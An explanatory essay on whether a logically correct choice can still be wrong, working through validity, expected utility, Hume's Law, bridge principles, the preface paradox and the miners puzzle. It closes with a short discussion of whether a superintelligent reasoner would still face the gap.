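# Whether the logically correct choice can be the wrong one, and whether superintelligence would close the gap

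## What makes a course of action logically correct, and what makes it correct?

Logic is the study of what follows from what. A person can reason without error and still make the wrong choice, perhaps because one of her premises was false or because she lacked a fact that would have changed her conclusion. People often praise a decision by calling it logical, which can mislead in such cases because there is a gap between the choice that correct reasoning recommends and the correct choice. Several fields study parts of this problem, including logic, ethics and decision theory, which is the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Research on artificial intelligence has added the question of whether a mind far more capable than any human one would still face the gap.

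"Logical" and "correct" each have several meanings, and people can easily switch between them without noticing. An ordinary decision is enough to show how the meanings differ.

### Valid and sound arguments

Ruth is an accountant in Leeds who earns £40,000 a year. A firm in London offers her £52,000. She reasons as follows:

1. I ought to take whichever job leaves me with more money at the end of the year.
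2. The London job would leave me with more money at the end of the year.
3. Therefore I ought to take the London job.

This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, so even an argument with absurd premises can be valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices.

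A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. Ruth's argument may not be sound. If she would pay £15,000 a year more in rent in London than in Leeds, the second premise is false, and she could have found the mistake with a spreadsheet. If her father is ill and she visits him every evening, it is also doubtful that she ought to take whichever job leaves her richer, and she can't settle that with a spreadsheet.

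However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguments with false premises, and even invalid ones, sometimes have true conclusions. Ruth might be right to move to London because she would be happier there, even though her argument about money fails. A mistake in reasoning can therefore occur without a mistake in choosing, and vice versa.

### What people mean by "logical"

Strictly speaking, "logical" applies only to valid derivations like the one above. But people also call a person illogical when her attitudes clash. The standard here is coherence, which means that a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, whether or not they are true or good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes someone who believes that Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, but disbelieves that she is at the museum and disbelieves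 that she is at the concert. At least one of these attitudes must be mistaken, which is a good reason to revise them. But a set of beliefs can be consistent even if every one of them is false.

Intentions can clash in much the same way. Suppose Ruth intends to take the London job, knows that it requires living in London, and intends to go on living in Leeds. Coherence requires her to change her plans, but it does not determine whether she should turn down the job or decide to leave Leeds. It also does not rule out terrible aims, provided that they fit together.

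Economists and decision theorists often have something more exact in mind, the choice with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

EU(option) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Suppose the London firm is young. Ruth thinks it has an 80% chance of lasting, an outcome she values at 100, and a 20% chance of folding within the year, which she values at 10. Staying in Leeds has a value of 70 and carries no risk.

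EU(London) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82

EU(Leeds) = 1 × 70 = 70

The rule of maximising expected utility favours London, and would until Ruth's estimate of the firm's chances fell to two-thirds, where the options tie. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on her 80% estimate, and the formula contains no check on where that number came from. If she took it from an optimistic recruiter, the advice will be poor even though her arithmetic is correct. The formula also contains no check on whether Ruth is wise to value the outcomes at 100, 10 and 70.

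### What people mean by "correct"

Suppose Ruth moves, and three months later the firm collapses because its founder had been hiding losses that no applicant could have discovered. Did she choose wrongly?

In one sense, Ruth was wrong to leave Leeds for a firm that went bankrupt. The objective ought concerns what would be best given all the facts, known and unknown, and given those facts she ought to have stayed. The evidence-relative ought concerns what it makes most sense to do given the evidence the person has. On Ruth's evidence the firm was a good bet, so in this sense she ought to have gone. Philosophers have also invented stranger cases to separate the two senses, including a famous one about trapped miners.

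Both oughts leave open the standard for judging one result better than another. One standard is how well Ruth's own life goes. Another is what is morally right, which includes what she owes other people. If she has promised her brother to share the care of their father, taking the London job might be morally wrong even if it would be very good for her and staying would make her miserable.

These distinctions are independent of each other. What would be best for Ruth given all the facts can differ from what morality requires of her given only her evidence. Anyone who says the logical choice was wrong therefore has to say by what standard and given what information.

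### Where a gap can come from

If a sound argument concludes that you ought to do A, then you ought to do A. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, and the conclusion of a valid argument must be true if its premises are. No further fact can make that conclusion false.

The "ought" has to keep the same sense throughout, though. A sound argument might show that Ruth ought to take the job in the evidence-relative sense, even though she ought to refuse it in the objective sense. The two statements do not contradict each other. Somebody who offers this as a case of perfect logic leading to the wrong answer is using the objective sense to judge a conclusion that is correct in the evidence-relative sense.

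A logically correct choice can be wrong in only a few ways. The most obvious is a false premise, like Ruth's belief about her finances.

The argument may also leave something out. Deductive logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. If Ruth's argument for London was sound, the news of her father's illness cannot undo it. So when a neglected fact does overturn a decision, either the argument relied on an unstated false premise, such as that nothing important weighs against the move, or it established less than Ruth thought. Perhaps it showed only that the London job has something in its favour, but she concluded that she ought to take it.

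There can also be a gap between the conclusion and the action. An argument ends in a statement, and Ruth still has to decide whether to believe it, form an intention and carry it out. The definition of validity doesn't cover any of these steps.

Finally, a "logical" choice may mean one that fits a coherent set of attitudes or maximizes expected utility, rather than one that follows by deduction. A sound argument guarantees a true conclusion, but neither coherence nor expected utility guarantees the correct choice. Ruth's attitudes can be coherent and her calculation accurate, and the job can still be wrong for her, even if her reasoning contains no faulty step.

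### No "ought" from an "is"

The first premise of Ruth's argument contains the word "ought" for a reason. According to the is-ought rule, also known as Hume's Law, premises that only describe how things are never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. The name comes from a 1739 passage in which David Hume complains that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how the second could be deduced from the first. The philosopher Gillian Russell quotes the passage at the start of her paper *How to Prove Hume's Law*.

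Without Ruth's first premise, the fact that the London job pays more doesn't imply anything about what she should do. Even if she adds the rent, the train fares, her father's prognosis and the survival rate of young firms, she can't draw a conclusion about what to do without a premise about what matters or what she should aim at.

Stated that simply, the rule has counterexamples. The best known come from the logician Arthur Prior, and Pigden's (2025) review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* presents them as a dilemma. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If the whole statement counts as a claim about what ought to be, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it doesn't, then adding the premise "tea-drinking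 is not common in England" leads to the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, although neither premise is an "ought" claim. The rule seems to fail in both cases. Russell lists Karl Popper and R. M. Hare among the rule's defenders and Philippa Foot and John Searle among those who reject some form of it. Prior is on both lists because he had endorsed the rule in 1949.

Russell responds by stating the rule more carefully and then proving it. In standard logics of obligation, something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world, where a "world" is a complete way things might be. If we change which worlds count as ideal but keep the ordinary facts the same, a purely descriptive statement keeps its truth value because it doesn't depend on the ideals, while the truth value of an "ought" statement may change. Suppose some descriptive premises are true, and a change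 of ideals would make an "ought" conclusion false. The premises would still be true after the change, and a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

This proof makes an exception for conclusions that the premises would make true whatever the ideals were. Prior's first argument fits this exception, since the fact about tea makes the "either-or" statement true no matter who ought to be shot. His second argument fails as a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are not purely descriptive. If tea-drinking is not common, the "either-or" statement is true only if its "ought" half is true.

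The exception also covers an objection from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Ruth cannot live in Leeds and London at once, she has no obligation to. This conclusion about obligation does follow from a plain fact, but it only rules out an impossible plan. Logic cannot rank the plans that remain, because a conclusion that holds under every set of ideals cannot favour one possible plan over another that some set of ideals would favour.

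In this sense, no recommendation follows from logic alone. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) makes a related criticism of attempts to build a self-contained logic of "ought". It argues that whether a person ought to do something depends on what she believes, what she wants and what the action would cause, and that the logical content of the sentences involved does not supply that information. Calculating expected utility does not solve the problem either. The formula gives two numbers, 82 and 70, but "choose the option with the higher number" is itself a claim about what one ought to do.

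As Pigden rightly argues, claims about what people ought to do are not mere matters of opinion just because they don't follow logically from descriptive facts. Russell's method also shows that no statement about the future follows from statements purely about the past, yet nobody infers from this that there are no truths about the future. The ordinary facts of a situation may even determine what is right in it, but the principle linking those facts to what is right would be a further truth, and not a truth of logic. A reasoner who knew every descriptive fact about Ruth would still need that principle, and Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about whether reason could supply it.

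### Superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who first proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", used the word "ultraintelligent" for any machine more intelligent than the smartest human (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*). The usual term is now "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost every area, from social skills and creativity in science to "general wisdom" (quoted in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*).

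Superintelligence did not exist in late November 2026, when Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described it as hypothetical and noted that there was no agreed technical threshold for its arrival. But progress has been speeding up. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported a finding from METR, an independent research group, that the AI company Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with human researchers still in control of the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the finding.

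If the "general wisdom" Bostrom mentions includes knowing what is worth doing, then a superintelligence would know this by definition, and part of the question about the gap would be settled without argument. Muehlhauser and Helm use a narrower notion of intelligence. They say that AI researchers' concepts of machine intelligence converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, whatever the goals are. This ability does not guarantee that a machine will be honest or modest, or that a moral argument will move it. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people tend to expect otherwise partly because they feel warmly about intelligence and so assume that other good qualities come with it.

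## Must you do what a valid argument tells you to do?

Ruth's argument for the London job is valid. According to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, it doesn't follow that she ought to believe the conclusion and act on it, even if she believes both premises, obvious as that step seems. In an influential series of writings that began in the 1970s, Harman argued that logic is about relations between propositions, which hold whether or not anybody thinks about them. A theory of reasoning is instead about what people should start, keep or stop believing, given what they already believe.

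Harman writes, in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "logical principles are not directly rules of belief revision". Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that "if p then q" and p together entail q. A few philosophers have challenged even this rule, but Harman's point holds even if it is valid, because the rule doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Someone who believes both "if p then q" and p could come to believe q, but she could also give up one of those beliefs or not think about the question any further.

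The natural way to connect logic with reasoning is to add the "simple rule" that if a person's beliefs entail a conclusion, she ought to believe it. This rule also forbids inconsistent beliefs. If Ruth's beliefs cannot all be true, then in classical logic all but one of them together entail that the remaining one is false. Under the simple rule she ought to believe that it is false, but she already believes that it is true, and nobody ought to believe both. So if the simple rule were right, logic would greatly constrain what people ought to believe.

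### Why the simple rule fails

Suppose Ruth believes that reputable recruiters only place people with healthy firms, and that her recruiter is reputable. These beliefs entail that the London firm is healthy. Then she reads that it hasn't paid its suppliers since March. Under the simple rule she still ought to believe that the firm is healthy, when she should obviously think again about the recruiter. The objection from belief revision is that a valid argument doesn't settle which of your beliefs to change if you find its conclusion incredible. Reflective equilibrium, as philosophers call the back-and-forth adjustment of principles and particular judgements, depends on being free to choose which to change.

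John Broome, a philosopher who works on rationality, added the bootstrapping objection. Every proposition entails itself. So if an encouraging horoscope leads Ruth to believe that the firm will flourish, her beliefs entail that it will, and under the simple rule she ought to believe it. The same would be true of any other belief she holds, however carelessly she formed it.

Harman also objected that drawing every valid conclusion would clutter the mind. "The London job pays £52,000" entails "the London job pays £52,000 or the Moon is hollow" and infinitely many equally useless statements, and Ruth would be foolish to spend her evening deriving them.

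Some consequences of a person's beliefs are impossible for her to work out, however much time she spends. The standard axioms of arithmetic entail theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If "ought" implies "can", then not everyone who accepts the axioms ought to believe these theorems. Philosophers call this the objection from excessive demands. It also counts against a strict ban on inconsistency, since a contradiction among someone's beliefs may be too hard for her to find.

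The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is the most troubling of these objections because it doesn't depend on laziness or lack of time. An author believes every claim in her book because she has researched each one carefully. She also knows that careful authors make mistakes, so she believes that at least one of the claims is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she has excellent evidence for every one of them, and it would be odd to drop a well-supported claim merely to make the set consistent. Under the simple rule, she ought even to believe that her book contains no errors, despite her good reason to think it does.

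### Bridge principles

Harman concluded that no informative rule connects logic with reasoning. But he had considered only a few candidates, and in a 2004 conference paper John MacFarlane set out to map the rest. He called them bridge principles. A bridge principle is a rule about what a fact about validity requires of someone's beliefs or choices, and it has this general form:

If A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then N(α(A₁), …, α(Aₙ), β(C))

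Here α and β stand for attitudes, such as believing or disbelieving, and N is a claim about which combinations of attitudes a person ought to have, may have or has reason to have. MacFarlane varied three things.

One is strength. Ruth might be obliged to follow her beliefs where they lead, or merely permitted to, or she might have a reason to do so that other reasons can outweigh. Another is polarity, which settles whether she has to believe the conclusion or only has to avoid disbelieving it. (These differ because she might have no view.) The last is scope, which is the position of the "ought" in the sentence:

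- **Narrow scope:** if Ruth believes the premises, then she ought to believe the conclusion.
- **Wide scope:** Ruth ought to make it the case that, if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion.
- **Both parts:** if Ruth ought to believe the premises, then she ought to believe the conclusion.

Combining three strengths, two polarities and three scopes gives eighteen principles, including the simple rule. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, counts seventy-two by also asking whether a principle covers full beliefs or degrees of belief, and whether it covers every valid argument or only those the person thinks are valid.

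Changing from narrow to wide scope removes two objections. Under a wide-scope principle Ruth can comply by giving up her trust in the recruiter, so the objection from belief revision no longer applies. Nor does the bootstrapping objection, because she automatically satisfies "if you believe p, believe p", whatever she thinks of p. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, finds this division of labour attractive, with logic determining which combinations of beliefs are coherent and Ruth choosing between them by looking at her evidence.

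We could revise the principle to meet the other objections too. Limiting it to consequences that Ruth recognises and has some reason to think about would deal with excessive demands and clutter. Weakening "ought" to "has a reason" would let the book's author give more weight to her reasons for modesty.

MacFarlane objected to two of these repairs. If people only had to respect the entailments they recognised, then knowing less logic would leave them freer to believe whatever they pleased. And if logic only supplied reasons that can be outweighed, a person might believe A, believe B, and blamelessly reject "A and B" because something else mattered more to her, which seems plainly wrong in simple cases. None of the principles he considered passes every test. He settled on two wide-scope principles, a reason to believe the consequences of one's beliefs and a strict obligation not to disbelieve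 them, and he accepted that the author in the preface paradox will fall short of some obligation whatever she does.

### What a bridge principle is for

Steinberger (2019) gives a better explanation in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*. He thinks the tests conflict because philosophers have used one rule for three different purposes. A *directive* guides someone who is making up her mind. An *evaluation* is a standard of correctness, whether or not anyone can tell when they have met it. An *appraisal* is a basis for praise and blame.

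In ordinary life, you can fail to meet a standard without being to blame. In Steinberger's example, you lend your bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to work. By the standard of producing the most happiness, lending her the bicycle was wrong. But nobody would blame you, and the standard couldn't have guided you, because you couldn't have foreseen the accident.

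If a bridge principle is an evaluation, it doesn't matter that people have short lives and limited memories, so the objections about clutter and excessive demands don't apply. The preface paradox doesn't arise either, because the ideal for each belief is presumably truth, and true beliefs never contradict each other. A strict wide-scope principle can therefore still hold as an ideal for every valid argument: nobody ought to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.

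A directive has to be something Ruth can follow, so Steinberger's candidate applies only to arguments that are valid in her best judgment. It gives her a reason whose weight depends on the context. The reason is effectively an obligation when only a few beliefs are involved, but modesty can outweigh it when she is dealing with a whole book of them. Appraisals fall somewhere between directives and evaluations, since we expect more of a professional logician than of a student in the first week of a logic course.

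Evershed doesn't think the number of beliefs is what matters, and he gives two good counterexamples. In the first, somebody believes that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3, and so on up to 10,000. When she learns that "less than" carries over from one pair to the next, her 9,999 beliefs entail that 1 is less than 10,000. Modesty about her beliefs doesn't excuse her from accepting this, even though the argument has thousands of premises. The second is a familiar argument for scepticism with only two premises. If you know that you are reading, then you know that you are not a brain in a vat. You don't know that you are not a brain in a vat. Therefore you don't know that you are reading. Both premises are hard to deny, yet most people reject the conclusion without seeming unreasonable.

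Evershed proposes starting from invalid arguments instead. If some premises do not entail a conclusion, then nobody ought to form a belief in that conclusion *by deducing it* from those premises. This restricts how people arrive at their beliefs but doesn't require them to believe anything, so the objections from belief revision, clutter and the preface paradox don't apply. It also doesn't rule out reaching the conclusion by other methods. "The sun has always risen" doesn't entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but Ruth may still infer it from experience.

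This principle seems right, and if it is, logic does govern reasoning to some extent. But the principle doesn't cover what Ruth should do when she meets an argument that *is* valid. The best remaining proposals on that question are Steinberger's wide-scope ideal and his reason of varying weight, and neither requires her to accept a conclusion merely because she already believes premises that entail it.

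### From belief to action

The simple rule has a version for choices, called the means-end requirement. If you intend to do something and believe you can't do it without taking a certain step, coherence requires you to intend that step. The requirement seems harder to accept when the end is bad.

Suppose a man intends to kill his uncle and believes he will have to buy poison to do it. If the requirement has narrow scope, he ought to buy poison because he has this intention. That can't be right. It's another, worse case of bootstrapping, since the man would create an obligation to buy poison simply by deciding to commit murder.

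If the requirement has wide scope, the poisoner ought to make it true that, if he intends to kill his uncle, he intends to buy poison. He can comply by giving up the intention to kill, which makes this reading attractive. Broome and Jonathan Dancy have both argued that requirements of coherence have this form.

But he can also comply by buying the poison, or by persuading himself that a pillow would work just as well, so that he no longer needs poison. The wide-scope reading doesn't rank these options. The nephew is equally coherent whether he repents or goes through with the murder, so to say that he ought to repent, we need a moral premise about murder. The wide-scope reading avoids the absurd result that logic requires him to buy poison, but a logically coherent choice can still be wrong.

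### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Niko Kolodny doubts that we have reason to be coherent at all. Suppose Ruth believes both that the London firm is solvent and that it isn't, and the accounts in front of her show that it is. She could restore consistency by dropping her belief that the firm is solvent, but that would take her further from the truth. Kolodny thinks a concern for consistency in such a case would be a fetish for "psychic tidiness". On his view, Ruth's mistake was to hold a belief that went against the evidence, and that belief would have been just as wrong on its own. People whose beliefs all follow the evidence will be coherent anyway, so we don't need a separate requirement of coherence.

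The case of the poisoner illustrates a similar doubt. If he forgets to buy the poison, he is less coherent than he might have been, but it is hard to see why anyone, including him, should regret it.

Broome and Alex Worsnip have both replied to Kolodny, at least about belief. Broome points out that Kolodny assumes the evidence never leaves a person free to believe either p or its denial. If it sometimes does, Ruth could follow her evidence in believing either one, and we would need something besides the evidence to explain why she mustn't believe both. Worsnip's reply concerns misleading evidence about one's own reasoning. Suppose Ruth has correctly read the accounts, which show that the firm is solvent. Then a doctor tells her, wrongly but credibly, that her new medication makes people misread figures. The accounts still support believing that the firm is solvent, but the doctor's warning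 supports believing that she has no good evidence of this. If she followed her evidence on both questions, she would believe "the firm is solvent, but my evidence doesn't show it", which is incoherent. If Worsnip is right about such cases, following the evidence doesn't always produce coherence, so Kolodny can't use it to explain coherence.

I think this casts some doubt on Kolodny's explanation, but it doesn't show that coherence is worth having for its own sake. Even if it is, it would be one consideration among others, and a weak one when the alternative to incoherence is murder.

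### Small doubts in long arguments

Ruth has so far believed her premises outright, but people are usually only fairly sure of theirs. Suppose an argument takes twenty steps, each step is 95% likely to be right, and the steps are independent of each other. The chance that all twenty are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So someone who would happily bet on any single step should bet against all twenty being true. To be 90% confident in all of them, she would need to be about 99.5% confident in each.

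Independence matters a great deal here. If the steps all rest on one ledger, and are all right or all wrong together, the chance that they are all right is 95%. If the errors are spread out so that no two ever occur together, it could be zero. The philosopher Hartry Field has proposed a bridge principle that covers all of these cases. Call a person's uncertainty about a statement, u, one minus her degree of belief in it. For any valid argument, her degrees of belief ought to satisfy

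u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

If a valid argument has one premise, Ruth should be at least as confident of the conclusion as she is of the premise. If it has two premises and she is 95% confident of each, her doubt about the conclusion should be no more than 10%. With twenty such premises, the limit on her doubt reaches 100%, so the argument's validity no longer sets a minimum for her confidence.

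Field's principle also makes the preface paradox less troubling. If a book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they all are is about 5%. The author can therefore be nearly certain of each claim and nearly certain that the book contains a mistake, without any conflict between her degrees of belief. Harman objected that people don't reason with precise degrees of belief because it is too complicated for them, and Evershed agrees that a principle of this kind demands too much to guide anyone.

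The conclusion's probability is at least 36%, since a faulty argument can still have a true conclusion. But if the argument is Ruth's only reason for believing something surprising, she shouldn't be much more confident than that. If she has strong independent evidence against the conclusion, she should become less confident in the steps as well. Long chains of plausible reasoning are a poor basis for drastic action, even when nobody can find a faulty step.

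### What an unlimited reasoner escapes

Steinberger notes that standard models of rationality describe agents who work out everything they can by thought alone but may be ignorant of any number of facts. How many of Harman's objections would apply to such an agent?

Clutter would hardly matter to a reasoner with unlimited resources, since it could derive useless consequences without effort. Excessive demands would matter much less too. For a real machine, however powerful, these objections weaken but still apply, because it couldn't store infinitely many beliefs or write out a proof with more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

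Another limit doesn't depend on size. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly sort every argument into valid and invalid. A machine that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one if the argument is valid, but if it's invalid the search may go on forever, and the machine has no general way to determine whether a proof is still to come.

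The reason is that for any computer program, one can write an argument whose premises describe how the program runs and whose conclusion is that it eventually stops, so that the argument is valid exactly when the program does stop. A machine that could sort all arguments into valid and invalid could therefore predict whether any program would stop. Turing had shown that no program can do this. His proof covers every algorithm, so extra speed and memory don't help, and no machine is logically omniscient. But this limit probably matters little for ordinary decisions. Ruth's argument about money takes a moment to check, and most arguments that people act on are not much harder.

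Any reasoner that can be wrong about facts would still face the preface paradox. Suppose a superintelligence holds a million independent beliefs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is about 63%. The superintelligence could handle this better than a human author, because it could do the calculations that Field's principle requires and so avoid inconsistency. But at least one of the beliefs it acted on would probably still be false, and it wouldn't know which.

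The problems of belief revision and bootstrapping don't come from limited brainpower. A better logician would trace more of the consequences of her beliefs, and so would more often find one that clashed with the evidence. She would then know that at least one of her premises was false, but she would need to know more about the world to find out which. If she had taken a premise from a horoscope, deduction could not make it a belief she ought to have. Unlimited powers of deduction also wouldn't settle what the poisoner should do, because he would be coherent whether he bought the poison or gave up the murder.

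## Is the gap only a lack of information?

Even a reasoner with unlimited powers of deduction may not know which of two mine shafts ten miners are in. Suppose the miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is about to reach them. The rescuers think the two shafts equally likely and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the two and kills only the miner lowest down.

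| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten drown |
| Block shaft B | All ten drown | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this case well known, and he credited it to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, turned it into a puzzle about logic:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
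2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
3. The miners are either in shaft A or in shaft B.
4. Therefore either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

Each premise sounds true and the argument looks valid. But the rescuers plainly ought to block neither shaft, as the expected number of survivors confirms:

E(block A) = E(block B) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

E(block neither) = 9

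If the rescuers thought there was a probability p that the miners were in shaft A, blocking it would save 10p miners on average. That is more than nine only if p is above 90%. Rescuers who were 85% sure of the location would probably be right, but they should still leave both shafts open.

The rescuers also know that blocking the right shaft would save everybody. So correct reasoning supports leaving both shafts open, even though they are certain that this is not the best choice in light of all the facts.

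### Objectivism and subjectivism

Objectivists think that a person always ought to do what is best given all the facts, including those she doesn't know. They therefore deny that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. One objection is that nobody can follow this "ought" without knowing all the facts. G. E. Moore, an early objectivist, replied that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best act. This doesn't help the rescuers, because they know that leaving both shafts open is not the best act.

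The objective "ought" also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which matters to the decision. Suppose leaving both shafts open would kill six miners instead of one. It would then save four, while a guess would save five on average, so the rescuers should guess. Yet in both versions they objectively ought to block the shaft the miners are in. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that objective oughts give only the order of the outcomes.

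Frank Jackson's drug case has the same structure. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe drug A, though she knows it isn't the best of the three. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, argues that objectivism would misguide her. If she believes she ought to give the perfect cure, and she intends to do what she believes she ought, she has to rule out drug A. She would then be taking a 50% risk of killing John to cure a minor skin complaint.

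Objectivists usually reply that Jill would be to blame if she gave B or C, but that this doesn't settle what she ought to do. Kiesewetter points out that this reply doesn't explain how Jill is supposed to arrive at the only reasonable choice, and Fox (2019) concludes that recent attempts to reconcile objectivism with guiding action have failed. Objectivism still has defenders, including Graham (2021), who tentatively accepts it for moral wrongness in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*.

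Subjectivists think that what a person ought to do depends on her information. Some mean her beliefs, but then she could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. The more plausible version refers to her evidence. On this view, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and at least one of the first two premises is false. Subjectivists accept only that if the rescuers *knew* the miners were in shaft A, they ought to block it.

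Kolodny and MacFarlane think that having to reject premises that seem so natural is a serious drawback, but Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks it is a minor one. Suppose the rescuers block shaft A on a guess and all ten miners survive. Even after learning where the miners were, we would still think the rescuers took an irresponsible risk and ought not to have blocked the shaft. Andrić suggests that the premises appeal to us because we hear them as claims about what it would be best to have happen. If the miners are in shaft A, it would be best if somebody blocked it.

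Andrić admits that other cases fit subjectivism less well. Oedipus had good evidence that the man he killed wasn't his father and that the woman he married wasn't his mother, but when he learned the truth, he judged that his acts had been wrong all along. Andrić does not resolve this tension.

### Advice from someone who knows more

Suppose a rescuer says she ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to disagree with her, and to be right. But if subjectivism is true, she was already right, and his reply is false.

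A subjectivist could say that the adviser's words give the rescuer new evidence and so make his advice true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser would then be talking about what she ought to do on different evidence, so he wouldn't be disagreeing with her. They also object that if she had reason to distrust him, she wouldn't learn where the miners were, and his advice would be false even though he knew.

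Kiesewetter, who defends the evidence-relative view, tries to solve the problem by taking time into account. In *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (2018), he criticises another defender, Michael Zimmerman, for tying "ought" to the evidence a person has now. This seems the right place to look for a solution, because a rescuer who asks what to do before the water arrives presumably wants an answer that reflects anything she can learn by then. But this approach still doesn't help with the adviser she has reason to distrust.

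Objectivists can easily explain the advice of someone who knows where the miners are. They have more trouble with an adviser who doesn't know this but understands how water moves. He knows that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off shaft A, sending all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide evenly, killing one miner. If they block B, all the water will go into A. He tells them to block A, which is good advice because it guarantees nine survivors. But blocking A can't be what they objectively ought to do, because the best choice is to leave both shafts open if the miners are in A, and to block B if they are in B.

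We might say that "ought" has two senses and that everybody is right in one of them. This removes the contradiction in the original argument, but the rescuer and her adviser would then be talking past each other, like a caller in Miami and another in Anchorage arguing about whether it is warm "here". The water expert's advice would also need a third sense, because it fits neither the rescuer's evidence nor all the facts. More advisers would require more senses, which Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

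The distinction between the objective ought and the evidence-relative ought is still useful, as long as we remember that many bodies of information lie between one person's evidence and the whole truth. When we discuss the gap, we mainly need to say which information we are using.

Partial knowledge of what is objectively best can even be a bad guide. Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* describes a version with 100 miners in which leaving both shafts open saves 90. You know that either you objectively ought to block shaft A or you objectively ought to block shaft B. Blocking either is a way of blocking a shaft, so you seem to know that you objectively ought to block a shaft. But you shouldn't act on this, because blocking one at random would save only 50 on average.

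*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), a reply on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, rejects the step from "you ought to block shaft A" to "you ought to block a shaft". Muñoz and Spencer think the step holds here, because an omniscient adviser who told you to block shaft A would in doing so be telling you to block a shaft. Either way, the advice to "block a shaft" would be dangerous on its own because it leaves out which one.

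### Which step of the argument fails?

Kolodny and MacFarlane keep all three premises and reject modus ponens, which the original argument uses once for each shaft. They add a shorter argument to show that this rule is at fault: the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open, so it isn't the case that they ought to block shaft A; if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block it; therefore the miners aren't in shaft A. But the rescuers can't discover where the miners are by thinking about their own obligations, and the same reasoning would show that the miners aren't in shaft B either.

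In their theory, an "ought" sentence is true or false relative to an information state, which is the set of possibilities that somebody's information leaves open. To evaluate "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block it", we narrow the set to the possibilities in which the miners are in A and ask what would be best. Blocking A would be best, so the premise is true. But the miners' being in A doesn't by itself narrow the rescuers' information. Both premises of the modus ponens step can therefore be true while its conclusion, that we ought to block A, is false.

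Kolodny and MacFarlane show that modus ponens is still safe when we know that the "if" part is true, or when the "then" part doesn't depend on anyone's information. For example, if the miners would have a jackhammer in shaft A and a blowtorch in shaft B, the rescuers can conclude that the miners have one or the other.

Willer's *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* (2012) uses much the same account of "if" and "ought" but keeps modus ponens valid. Willer proposes testing an argument by adding each premise to our information before evaluating the conclusion. If we add "the miners are in shaft A", then relative to the new information we ought to block A, as modus ponens requires. But this logic is not monotonic, so adding a premise can make a valid argument invalid. "It is not the case that we ought to block shaft A" follows from itself, but it no longer follows once we add that the miners are in A. Reasoning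 by cases also fails. In each case the rescuers suppose they have information they actually lack, so they can't apply the conclusion to their real situation.

In *What we know and what to do*, Charlow (2011) traces the puzzle to a common assumption that whatever is best in a large set stays best when we remove some of its rivals. If the best restaurant in Manhattan is in SoHo, for example, it must also be the best restaurant in SoHo. Charlow proves that as long as we assume this about "ought", the puzzle comes back even without modus ponens. But the assumption is false in the miners case. Leaving both shafts open is best when the miners could be in either, but it stops being best when we rule out shaft B. Information changes how the options rank, as well as which possibilities remain.

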